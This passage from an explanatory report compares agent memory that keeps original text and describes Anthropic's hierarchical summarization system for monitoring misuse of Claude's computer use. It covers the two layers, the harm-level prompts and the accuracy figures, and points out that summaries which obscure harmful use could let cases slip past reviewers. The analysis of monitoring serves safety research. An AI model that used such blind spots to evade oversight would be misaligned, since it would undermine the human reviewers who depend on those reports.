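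Separate evidence supports keeping a pointer to the original text. Zheng and colleagues stored every message unchanged and trained an agent to search them once it had the question. It scored 66.8%, compared with 37.7% for the best system that stored condensed memories. Before training, the agent scored 48.6% and did no better than that system on questions about time. An found no detectable difference in accuracy between storing the original text alone and storing it with extracted facts. A gist stored with its original text may therefore save tokens without reducing accuracy, but nobody seems to have tested a stated purpose and a pointer together.

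### Asking whether anything is harmful

A company that monitors its AI system for misuse starts with the question "Is anything here harmful?", which is too broad to show a leaf summarizer what to look for. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic handled this after October 2024, when it released a version of its model Claude that can operate a computer. Existing classifiers checked one interaction at a time for known harms, so they could miss harms that nobody had listed or that appear only over many interactions. For example, a request to click a button may be part of a software test or one of thousands from a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

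Anthropic's tree has two layers. Each leaf reads one interaction (a prompt and Claude's response), which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and summarizes it in a few hundred tokens. The summarization prompt, which Anthropic hasn't published in full, asks for the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. The layer above reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and reports what kinds of use they show and what harm might result. It also cites representative interactions so that a human reviewer can check the original text.

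The leaves therefore answer narrower questions that apply to any interaction, harmful or not. This matters for the click farm, where each click is like a bridge fact. If the leaves only classified interactions as harmful or harmless, they would probably label every click harmless, and the step above would have nothing to add up. Because they always record the intent and the outcome, the step above can detect a thousand similar clicks.

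To decide which reports a person should read, Anthropic adds a list of harm levels, with examples of each, to the summarizing prompt. It can do this for single interactions or for a user's overall pattern. It also tells the model to flag clearly harmful use that the list doesn't cover. According to Sumers and colleagues, this instruction caught attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list for computer use didn't explicitly include. They don't say how many such cases there were or how many the listed examples alone would have caught, so this is evidence that the instruction can work but not of how often it does.

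Anthropic's safety staff compared a sample of leaf summaries, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These rates are high for such strong compression, though summaries with minor faults still passed. The raters also judged completeness one interaction at a time, as OpenAI's labelers did with passages from novels, so they couldn't tell whether a summary left out something that matters only in combination with other interactions.

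Sumers and colleagues report no figures for the upper layer. They say that its reports were highly reliable and that they measured precision (the share of flagged cases that were really harmful) and recall (the share of harmful cases that the system flagged). Reviewers read the upper-layer report first, and read the original prompts, both the cited ones and a random sample, only if they agreed that the report suggested a violation. This procedure exposes false alarms well. But if a report made harmful use look harmless, the reviewer would usually have stopped there, so the team could have measured high recall without counting the harmful cases that the summaries obscured.
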